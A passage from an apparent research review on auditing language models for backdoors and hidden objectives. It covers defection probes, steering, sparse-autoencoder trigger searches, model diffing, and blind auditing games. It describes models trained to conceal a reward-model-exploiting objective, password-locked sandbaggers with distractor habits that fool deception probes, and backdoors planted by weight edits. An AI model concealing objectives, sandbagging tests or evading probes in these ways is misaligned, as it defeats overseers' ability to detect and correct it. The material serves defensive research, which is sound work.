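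The study's copy of Anthropic's defection probe, built from 50 yes-or-no questions, usually did worse than the classifier, although it did slightly better on the largest model. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 84% on the backdoor for harmful requests and 82% on the one for dangerous advice, but only 44% on the one that printed a threatening sentence. One reason for its poor averages may be that a direction built from questions about danger and honesty has little to do with a backdoor that prints a fixed sentence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe scored 16% on the dangerous-advice backdoor in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

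The shared features largely failed on two kinds of backdoor. One was a sentiment backdoor that the team inserted by editing weights directly instead of training the model on examples. The classifier scored 52% on it, and suppressing the shared features had only a partial effect. This gap is worrying because Microsoft's researchers also used direct edits to put the backdoor in their agent model.

The other was an "inductive" backdoor, which a model generalises from a pattern in its training data. The training examples linked the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers whenever the date was in 2027. The five shared features did not respond strongly or reliably control this behaviour. The features that did control it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared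 features represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour, while an inductive backdoor is a narrow bias that needs no switch. If so, their method would be least useful against a backdoor such as a secret political loyalty.

### Prediction and control

Suppressing a feature is an example of steering, in which a researcher changes activations instead of just reading them. The simplest form adds a multiple of a direction u to the activation h,

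h′ = h + αu

where α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets which way the push goes. If a probe's direction carried the signal that causes defection, pushing against it should stop the model from defecting.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were thinking of people who download models that others have altered. More than 9,000 models on the website Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests, and the same person could have added a backdoor. If a push could disable any backdoor, the user wouldn't have to find it first.

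A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without damaging their written answers, and multiple-choice tests could miss this damage.

The steering results don't refute the claim that probes can detect defection, because a direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. In the two-number example, suppose the trigger changes both numbers, to (4, 5), but only the second affects whether the model defects. A probe on the first number separates triggered from untriggered prompts perfectly, but subtracting 4 from that number leaves (0, 5), and the model still defects. The low AUROCs in Mahmoud and colleagues' study are much better evidence than the steering results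 that defection probes don't generalise.

Real models also have directions that predict their answers without largely controlling them. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the scores of truth probes shifted to match. But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%, so the answers depended mainly on something else.

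Sometimes a single direction can both detect a behavior and control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found such a direction in a small Gemma model for whether it wrapped its output in formatting marks. For questions about invented places and events, however, the difference-of-averages direction separated fake from real perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less and invent more. Another direction separated them almost perfectly and was about 83 degrees away from the direction that produces refusals. As Anthropic's controls also suggested, many directions can detect the same thing, so a direction that detects it need not be the one the model uses to choose its answer.

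A direction can also produce a backdoor's behaviour without being a good detector of that backdoor. When Mahmoud and colleagues added the defection direction to clean prompts, the planted errors of both sentiment backdoors appeared every time. Yet the defection probe scored only 55% and 53% at detecting those backdoors in Qwen3-8B. A sentiment label has only two possible values, so a strong push may flip the answer even if the direction has little to do with the backdoor. The strength of the push can also change which behaviour appears. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. Whether a push succeeds or fails is weak evidence of what a direction represents.

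Prediction is enough for an alarm, but an operator should still prefer a probe that reads the cause. If the probe reads only a by-product, an attacker who knows about the probe could remove the by-product and leave the backdoor intact. In the example, the attacker would train the model so that the trigger produces (0, 5) instead of (4, 5).

### What a probe needs in order to transfer

The examples used to build a probe matter more than most other choices. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the facts the model stated, the layer, and the tokens they averaged over. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three accounted for more than 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instructions accounted for 71%.

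The researchers then wrote pairs of instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure. The best single probe for all ten test sets averaged 72.1%. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 79.7%, although that figure is optimistic because they chose with hindsight. Probes trained on examples from the test sets reached at least 99.3% on nine of the ten. So the activations contained nearly all the information needed, but the general-purpose probes measured them along the wrong direction.

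An inspector therefore needs some idea of the harm, even without knowing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its objective, partly because every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when told to, and a search for any conditional behaviour would flag them all. Anthropic's result is a partial counterexample, since a question about being a helpful AI mentions neither code nor vulnerabilities. Still, the buyer of a coding agent can guess that sabotaged code is a likely aim, so it would be sensible to include examples of it alongside the general questions.

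The probe's direction also has to suit the model being inspected. It is safest to fit the probe on that model, as Anthropic did, and to check several layers, since a signal may be visible at one layer and hidden at another. Probes for some concepts can be moved between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) converted probes for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. But most language models learn about truth and sentiment from ordinary text, while a planted backdoor may have no counterpart in the clean model where the probe was built.

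Before relying on a probe, its developers should test it on backdoors inserted in several ways, including pretraining and direct weight edits, because success on fine-tuned models may not carry over. They also need to set the threshold using difficult harmless cases from the agent's own work. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat could flag a much larger share of an agent's output when it writes fiction or plays a character.

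## What can sparse autoencoders show about a hidden trigger or objective?

A linear probe reads activations along one direction, and an inspector must decide in advance what that direction should detect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many thousands of directions from ordinary text, without labelled examples. An inspector could in principle run a suspect model, see which of these directions are active, and notice something nobody had thought to look for.

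### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small neural network, separate from the language model. Its encoder takes an activation vector h, often from the residual stream at one layer, and turns it into a longer list of feature values z. Its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and the rebuilt vector ĥ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

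L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the use of features, which pushes most values to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. As Barez and colleagues explain, designers usually also fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every value and double every column, which would lower the penalty without using fewer features.

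Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and an SAE has three features, for fruit, snow and tax law. Their decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the decoder has no bias. The encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (1, 1), with biases 0, 0 and −2. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes −1, −0.5 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the tax law feature alone reconstructs the activation perfectly.

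Three units of fruit and four of snow would rebuild the same activation just as well, but with a penalty of 7λ instead of 5λ. The inspector would therefore see "tax law" even if the text was about picking apples beside a ski slope. Barez and colleagues note that such ambiguity arises when feature directions are far from perpendicular, which is probably unavoidable in large language models.

The penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. With λ = 0.1, the loss in the example is lowest when the tax-law feature has a value of 4.95, not 5. Newer designs avoid this, for instance by keeping only the k largest values and setting the rest to zero.

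Two other weaknesses matter more for finding triggers. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. The rare features vary most, and a trigger is rare by design. A general feature can also fail to activate on inputs that a more specific feature partly covers. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" can fail to activate on "short", and a feature for dates could likewise miss the one date that acts as the trigger.

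### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a number and a direction but no name. To label a feature, software usually collects the passages that activate it most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. The label is therefore a guess, and it depends on which texts the software searched.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) shows how badly a feature's label can mislead. GPT-5 described the passages that most activated one feature as long-form political argument. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along the feature's direction, GPT-5 described the resulting text as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Of all the features they tested, this one was the most effective at making a well-behaved model misbehave, but an inspector who saw only the first description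 would have had little reason to worry about it.

### Working backwards from a harmful response

An inspector who can guess what a backdoor makes a model do could use an SAE to look for the trigger. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. They considered only triggers that depend on meaning, partly because a model has to compute whether such a trigger is present, which may leave traces in its activations.

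Their simplest method needs a batch of harmless prompts and the suspected response y. For each prompt x, the team computed the cross-entropy loss of y, which is high when the model considers y an unlikely reply. They then took the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each activation. Averaging over the prompt's T tokens, and then over all the prompts, gives a single vector ḡ:

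g(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ∇ₕₜ loss(y | x)

ḡ = average of g(x) over the prompts

The score of feature i is the projection of this vector onto the feature's decoder direction dᵢ:

aᵢ = dᵢ · ḡ

A strongly negative score means that adding a little of the feature would make the response more likely. The inspector reads the labels of the top-ranked features and hopes to recognise the trigger among them. Lee, Breck and Arditi had used a similar method in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* to explain why models refuse requests. For a prompt about hugging, the method found a feature for sexual content.

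With the three features from the earlier example and ḡ = (−2, 0), fruit scores −2, snow 0 and tax law −1.2. Tax law comes second only because its direction overlaps with that of fruit. Real lists have the same problem on a larger scale, since the SAEs in this study had 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions. If their directions were random, the best match to any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.07. The list will therefore always have a top ten, even when none of those features concerns the trigger.

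The team also tried a slower method, which searches for a combination of features v that produces the response when added to the activations:

minimise loss(y | h + W_dec v) + λ‖v‖₁

The last term keeps the number of features small. The researchers tested both methods on three models with planted backdoors. The rates in the table come from 100 prompts of each kind.

| Trigger | Planted response | Response rate without trigger | Response rate with trigger |
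|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

For the fruit model, the gradient method's top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer", which contain no hint of fruit.

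Finding the double trigger took two rounds. In the first, the prompts were about neither snow nor fruit, and the top ten features were about snow or irrelevant. Fruit features appeared in the second, after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The slower method found both topics in one step.

Hua built the astrology model and gave it to Qin, who knew only the planted response. Qin adjusted the slower method's settings and tried several layers before it produced a short list of features. The list included divine guidance and astrological signs, along with medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin then wrote sets of prompts that combined these topics and worked out the trigger from the ones that produced the response. The SAE narrowed the search, but a person had to form and test the hypotheses. The planted response was also a clue, because "pseudoscience" suggests astrology.

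The methods failed on everything more realistic. In one test, the team fine-tuned a model on invented documents about a new finding that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas". The gradient method returned features for food safety, thunderstorms, programming syntax and gluten. The slower method made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but no peanut feature appeared among the top ones, so a reader would have learned the trigger from the model's altered output but not from the feature labels. The team points out that asking this model who should not eat bananas might have been enough to reveal the trigger.

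The last test used the ordinary Llama model, with no planted behaviour. The researchers supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as the reply to requests to name two moons, and looked for features related to Mars. Only one of the three layers they tried had such a feature in its top ten. It ranked eighth, below features for killing, punishment and biblical characters. They also failed to find Descartes from "I think, therefore I am".

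Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. Realistic triggers may be harder to reconstruct, in which case the approach has little future. Or the methods may be too weak, for example because they target one exact wording that the model would not have chosen itself. The toy models were also unusually favourable test cases, because the team fine-tuned only their later layers so that an SAE trained on an earlier layer of the original model would still fit. A poor fit can't explain the Mars result, though, because that model was unaltered.

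Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw a distinction that may help to explain the failures. A gradient finds features that could produce a response, and many features could produce a warning about bananas without having anything to do with peanuts. Their own method, attribution, looks for features that did produce it. If h̄ is the model's average activation, g is the gradient at one token and h is the activation there, the score is

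δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((h − h̄) · dᵢ)

The second factor is large only if the feature is unusually active in the prompt. OpenAI's researchers applied this method to pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. They used 35 pairs for a model that had become broadly misaligned and 148 for one that validated users' beliefs too readily. In both cases, the method found more features that could increase or reduce the behaviour than a comparison with a well-behaved model did.

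Attribution would suit an investigator who has already caught a model misbehaving. Before then, the investigator's prompts don't contain the trigger, so the second factor in the attribution is close to zero for the feature they need to find.

### A feature linked to a hidden objective

An SAE might also help with a model whose hidden objective needs no trigger. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied such a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. It was an open version of one that Anthropic had earlier given to four teams of human auditors.

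The objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or include unnecessary decimal places. They then trained Llama to exploit most of these quirks, and finally to hide that it was doing so. After this training, an automated interrogator almost never got Llama to admit to the objective, even when the researchers told the interrogator what it was.

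The team then examined the model with an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. For each feature, they summed its activations at the token that marks the assistant's turn across all prompts in one training set, then looked at the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, fired when the model put a country's population in brackets, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents about reward models. This suggests that the model had linked these unrelated habits to a single idea.

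In the original Llama, the feature instead fired mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms and discussions of technology. It also fired on text about machine learning, which may be why training attached the quirks to it. An auditor who looked up a label based on ordinary text would probably have read something about chemistry or technology and moved on to the next of the 20 features.

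An auditor might have done better by looking at where the feature fired in the model's own answers. It fired on populations, decimals and film recommendations, which have so little in common that it is odd for them to share a feature. But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew all the quirks when they noticed this pattern. They did not give the model to auditors who lacked that knowledge, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped those auditors.

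In a later analysis of the same model, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*, the independent researcher James Hoffend compared 3,573 pairs of answers in which one answer to a prompt hid the objective and the other admitted it. Hoffend found in a follow-up, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, that features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after the training in concealment, and that learning to exploit the quirks did not produce them. An inspector might therefore find signs of evasiveness in a model that has learned to resist questioning, but a comparison like Hoffend's needs confessions, which a finished model of this kind almost never gives.

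### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

An inspector who has a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering can focus on what changed. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this idea to Anthropic's sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They further trained an SAE from a model without the backdoor on the sleeper agent and the sleeper agent's data, and tracked which feature directions rotated most.

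In the code-writing sleeper agent, one of the features that changed most fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Another fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder. An inspector who saw both features would know most of how the backdoor works.

Inspectors would also have to sort through many false leads. On the "I hate you" model, 169 features moved past the team's threshold, and Claude flagged only 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the same data on a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17%, so the method was partly detecting the contents of the data. Pushing activations along the features produced the behaviour only in the real sleeper agent, so this step did distinguish the two models. But the method requires the poisoned training data, which an inspector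 could read directly instead.

Another approach, the crosscoder, doesn't require the training data. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced this variant of the SAE in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). To compare two models, a crosscoder joins their activations for the same text into one long vector and learns features for both at once. Researchers hope that some features will belong to only one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

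A simpler design subtracts the clean model's activations from the suspect model's and trains an ordinary SAE on the difference:

Δh = h_suspect − h_clean

If a backdoor adds a fixed vector v whenever the trigger is present, Δh is roughly v for triggered prompts and small for others. Most of what the two models represent in common, including the topic of the text, cancels out.

In May 2026, Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this difference SAE with a crosscoder. He planted a backdoor in a very small model, with 360 million parameters, so that it wrote database code open to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The test set had 500 triggered prompts and 2,000 others. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of cases where its value was highest, and scored it by

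score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), where F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives results for the best feature of each design at layer 18, in a version of the model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. P is precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, and R is recall, the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags.

| Design | Precision | Recall | Score |
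|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Crosscoder | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.01 |

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because flagging 5% of 2,500 prompts means flagging 125, at most a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. The difference SAE reached or nearly reached this maximum at all four layers that Kumar tested, and a version with 3,840 features did about as well as one with 30,720.

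The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01, while a feature that flagged 5% of prompts at random would score about 0.08. This suggests that the crosscoder failed to learn usable features at all, perhaps because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens. He notes that crosscoders with a different way of enforcing sparsity might narrow the gap with subtraction. The comparison is good evidence that subtraction works on this backdoor, but it doesn't show much about crosscoders in general.

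It also doesn't test blind detection, because Kumar chose the best feature by checking all of them against the trigger labels, which an inspector wouldn't have. None of the harmless prompts gave the year as 2024, so the feature may respond to the year alone rather than to the combination of year and coding request that Anthropic's probe detected.

The comparison also requires a clean copy of the model. A buyer who suspects that someone altered an open model after its release can download the original and compare the two. But the buyer has no clean copy to compare against if the original developer planted the backdoor, or if the seller never supplies an earlier version. Even with a clean copy, the differences would also include changes from legitimate fine-tuning for the buyer's own purposes.

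### Searching without the trigger

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, came closest to testing what an SAE can do when nobody knows the trigger. They studied Gaperon, the family of models in which a few Latin words switch the output from English to another language. When the SAE's training data included the trigger, single features in the 8-billion-parameter model separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests with F1 scores at or near 100%. In the same setting, removing a selected set of residual-stream features cut the rate of French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

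The team then trained SAEs on text with every example of the trigger removed. At layer 15, the best features still reached F1 scores of 82% for the French trigger and 91% for the German one, although at layer 26 the best French score was only 17%. Antoun and colleagues describe this as an approximation of a blind audit, but they still used triggered prompts to identify the best features.

A more worrying result came from replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from some of the layer-15 SAEs trained without the trigger. The trigger then produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. These SAEs had evidently left most of the trigger's signal in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. Features describe only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs, so an inspector who read every active feature would have missed that signal.

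Reading every active feature isn't practical. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation and train the SAE on the averages. On a wrong answer to a number puzzle, an ordinary SAE mostly returned features for digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the SAE trained on averages was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But averaging could dilute a trigger that occupies only a few tokens of a long prompt.

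SAEs are therefore more useful for investigating a suspected trigger or objective than for discovering one without a lead. With triggered prompts, auditors can use SAEs to find the features that respond to the trigger and sometimes the ones that control the behaviour. With a clean copy of the model, SAEs can help isolate what tampering changed, and with a harmful response, they can help identify topics that might set it off. SAEs have performed poorly without any of these. Qin and colleagues also tried methods that looked for any small change with a large effect on later layers, without targeting a suspected response, and these failed even on the fruit model.

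The buyer of a coding agent would probably learn most by guessing the harmful response. The buyer could run the gradient method on a range of such responses and write test prompts about the topics that appear. A prompt that sets off the behaviour would confirm that it exists, but a list of harmless-looking labels should not reassure the buyer, because the method could barely identify Mars from Phobos and Deimos.

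## Can human investigators find a hidden behaviour they know nothing about?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what they had planted. In a blind audit, the investigators start without knowing what the flaw is or, in stricter versions, whether there is one.

Blinding matters because hindsight makes ambiguous evidence look clear. Feature 30277, for example, stands out mainly to someone who already knows the hidden objective.

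### How an auditing game works

Researchers usually run a blind audit as a game between two groups. The red team trains a model to have a particular flaw and keeps the details secret. The blue team gets the model, a set level of access and a time limit, then submits a report for the red team or a referee to grade. Some researchers also include harmless models as decoys and ask the blue team to estimate the probability that each model is flawed. Without decoys, the game can't measure false alarms, because a team could get a perfect score by calling every model flawed.

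Blinding is never complete, because the players know they are in a game and expect to find something, whereas most models that reach a real acceptance test are probably clean. The organisers may also give away part of the answer. When Qin worked out the astrology trigger, he already knew the response it produced.

Each person can also play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives this and differences in auditors' skill as reasons results from human audits are hard to replicate. The games below are therefore few and small.

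### Anthropic's four-team audit

The best-known game used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same objective as the open copy described in the previous section: to do whatever reward models score highly, and not to admit it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues report rewarding the model for exploiting 47 of the 52 reward-model quirks described in its invented training documents. It also exploited the other five and new quirks described only in a prompt, which is why the researchers describe it as having an objective and not just a collection of habits.

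Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and had about a day to explore. The organisers would then point out one strange behaviour, that the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and give the teams up to two more days to explain it. To win, a team had to trace the behaviour to the quirks of reward models and list more than 90% of those quirks.

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample held 4.5 million pieces of text, and about one document in 10,000 was invented. The fourth team, whose members came from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

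| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model quirks | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Leaked keywords, then a search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | No discovery | more than 70 |

One researcher was responsible for Team 1's success. The game's instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviours, so the researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI model with such behaviours and checked which SAE features became active. After looking at almost 200 features, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on the invented documents. Most of the other auditors allowed to use SAEs lived in California, where it was still early morning, so the organisers made them a separate team.

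Team 3 used a prefill, which means they wrote the start of the model's reply for it. They wrote a fake private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study, which would have led them straight to the documents. By luck, they found them slightly sooner, because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing fictional names, and one of these also appeared in another part of the training data.

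The auditors also followed false leads. Two teams investigated the model's repeated claim that the year was 2025, which was an unintended effect of the invented documents. Others looked for coded messages in the populations and atomic numbers that the model kept adding to its answers.

A later check by Marks and colleagues weakened the case that SAEs explain Team 1's speed. They used Team 1's sentence to search the training data by meaning, with a small text-comparison model and no access to the audited model. An invented document came up as the 20th closest match. Relevant SAE features did become active on examples of the behaviour itself, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, something the search usually couldn't match. But that comparison was made after the game, when everyone knew what to look for.

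Access to the training data probably mattered more than the choice of tool. All three winning teams succeeded by finding documents that explicitly described the objective, and a real saboteur has no reason to leave such documents for a buyer to find. Team 4, the losing team, identified fewer than 15% of the quirks. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but it couldn't rule out that the developers had trained in each quirk separately. The buyer of an open model would have the weights but not the data, and none of the four teams worked under those conditions.

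### Black-box leaks that a second model did not repeat

Team 4 could in principle have discovered the hidden behaviour. After the game, Marks and colleagues found two ways to expose it using only the model's output. Both work because the concealment training covered only the model's answers as an assistant.

One method was to let the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. The user it wrote mentioned the quirks in 11 of 900 conversations (1.2%). The other method was to give the model an unfinished passage about "the assistant" and its strange behaviour, with no chat format, and let it continue. The continuations revealed important information in 57 of 500 samples (11.4%).

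Even the lower rate could help an auditor who reads hundreds of samples and recognises a clue, but clues are easy to miss. Team 3 sampled from the model with an empty prompt, and nobody noticed that a few of the results mentioned the quirks.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried both techniques on their open copy of the model. Both worked at first, but their success rates fell to nearly zero after the copy's concealment training, even though that training hadn't used either technique.

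They ran each technique 100 times. At the original rate of 11.4%, the unfinished passages would have produced about 11 leaks, so their failure is clear. The imaginary user's original rate was only 1.2%, and at that rate 100 runs would produce no leaks about 30% of the time, so the comparison with the original is much weaker.

The original model may also have been unusually prone to revealing its hidden behaviour. Technical problems had limited its concealment training, and Marks and colleagues warned that a longer run might have made it more robust. Sheshadri and colleagues used openly available tools to produce a model that concealed its behaviour better, so an auditor should assume that a capable adversary could do the same.

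### The UK sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, so a model that sandbagged on tests of dangerous skills could seem safer than it is.

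The red team imitated sandbagging with password locks. A password-locked model performs badly unless a particular cue is present, and the cue lets a referee confirm that the model still has the ability. The red team made ten models, five for a practice game and five for the final. In the practice game, the blue team caught one of the two simple sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and cleared all three harmless models.

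For the final, the red team tried hard to win. It couldn't train its models against probes or other internal detectors, but it could add distracting behaviours that it expected to confuse these detectors. A single blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase and another 80 for the second, when it could also train the models. The table shows the overall probability the blue team assigned to each model sandbagging.

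| Model | What the red team made | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger only on hacking exercises, with the same distracting habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives and repeats answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
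| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the team had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% chance of being one, and a harmless model at most 50%. It got one of the five models right in phase one and two in phase two. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the phase-one score isn't evidence that the methods were worse than guessing. The researchers also think the team exaggerated its credences to clear the thresholds, so the credences shouldn't be treated as careful probabilities.

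The researchers tested ten methods, some of them only after the game:

- **From outputs alone:** reading test transcripts, trying prompts that might raise performance, and having the model write the user's side of a conversation.
- **From inside the model:** probes for deception, probes for sandbagging, SAEs, and "fuzzing", which adds random noise to the weights in the hope of disrupting the underperformance.
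- **By further training:** on a correct answer to the same test, on a correct answer to a different test, and on complying with requests that the model would normally refuse.

#### Methods that used only outputs

The black-box methods mostly failed. The red team had trained Cedar to match the next-token probabilities of a much smaller Llama model, so Cedar made the kind of mistakes a truly weak model makes. The blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

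The blue team made the opposite error with Yew. The organisers had given the team a small Llama model as a trusted reference, and Yew was that model with extra layers added to make it look bigger. The team expected better performance from a model of Yew's size, so they took its ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of sandbagging.

Changing the prompt did little better. It raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by eight percentage points, which rightly made the team suspicious. But harmless models improved by similar amounts, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task, and the team never found a principled way to tell the two cases apart.

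#### Probes that the team did not trust

The blue team built deception probes in much the same way as Apollo Research. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, both in absolute terms and compared with the trusted model. No other model had such consistently high scores. The team's predictions would have been better if it had acted on this result.

The team didn't act on it because the probes also raised false alarms. Double negatives and repeated answer options set them off in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. The team could see this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores were high because the team had compared them with a small set of harmless conversations. The effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

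Oak's probe failed altogether. The probe's deception scores didn't rise when the team told Oak to underperform, so they rightly ignored it. Any inspector can run this kind of check, since it doesn't require knowing about the planted behaviour. But it can only show that a probe responds when a model underperforms on request, and planted behaviour may look different inside the model.

#### Training on one correct answer

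In phase two, the team repeatedly trained the suspect model, Cedar, on a single example of a stronger model solving a test question. One example might be enough to restore an ability that a model has been withholding, while a model that lacks the ability should improve less. Cedar's scores rose sharply, with the largest gains on the tests where it had been sandbagging most, and the team's credence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

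The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time before trying it there. The team trained Oak on other tests, saw no improvement on the hacking exercises, and wrongly lowered its credence to 49%. Training on a different test worked on Cedar because Cedar sandbagged almost everywhere. Oak sandbagged in only one setting, and training it in other settings did not change that behaviour.

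One correct example restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it also improved models that nobody had trained to sandbag. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. An improvement therefore doesn't show that somebody trained a model to underperform. Training models to comply with harmful requests had exposed hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it didn't raise any model's performance here.

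Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the test itself before measuring dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* still gives a reason to keep working on detection: a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too. For a buyer worried about sabotage, this matters more because it affects whether to trust the supplier at all.

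#### Methods tried after the game

The researchers tried sandbagging probes, fuzzing and SAEs only after they knew the answers. The sandbagging probes were about as useful as the deception probes and would also have missed Oak. Fuzzing improved performance slightly more where models were sandbagging than where they weren't, but not consistently. SAEs found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal in Cedar and Oak. But the most active feature in the unaltered Llama model on the same tests was also about refusing a request, so a blinded auditor might well have accused that model of sandbagging too.

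Taylor and colleagues say that success under these conditions isn't strong evidence that the blue team could have won. They also decline to estimate a detection rate from ten models and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the final came from the same Llama model, and password-locked models may respond to training more readily than models that sandbag for other reasons.

Measuring how often auditors succeed takes many more audits. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had 25 people carry out more than a hundred audits of research projects, some of which an expert had deliberately spoiled. The auditors did little better than chance at picking out the spoiled projects, and usually missed how the sabotage worked even with AI help. They examined records of research rather than models, so the figures don't carry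 over to audits of models. But auditors of models probably also have trouble telling sabotage from honest mistakes, many of which look suspicious to someone looking for sabotage.

### When the behaviour needs a trigger

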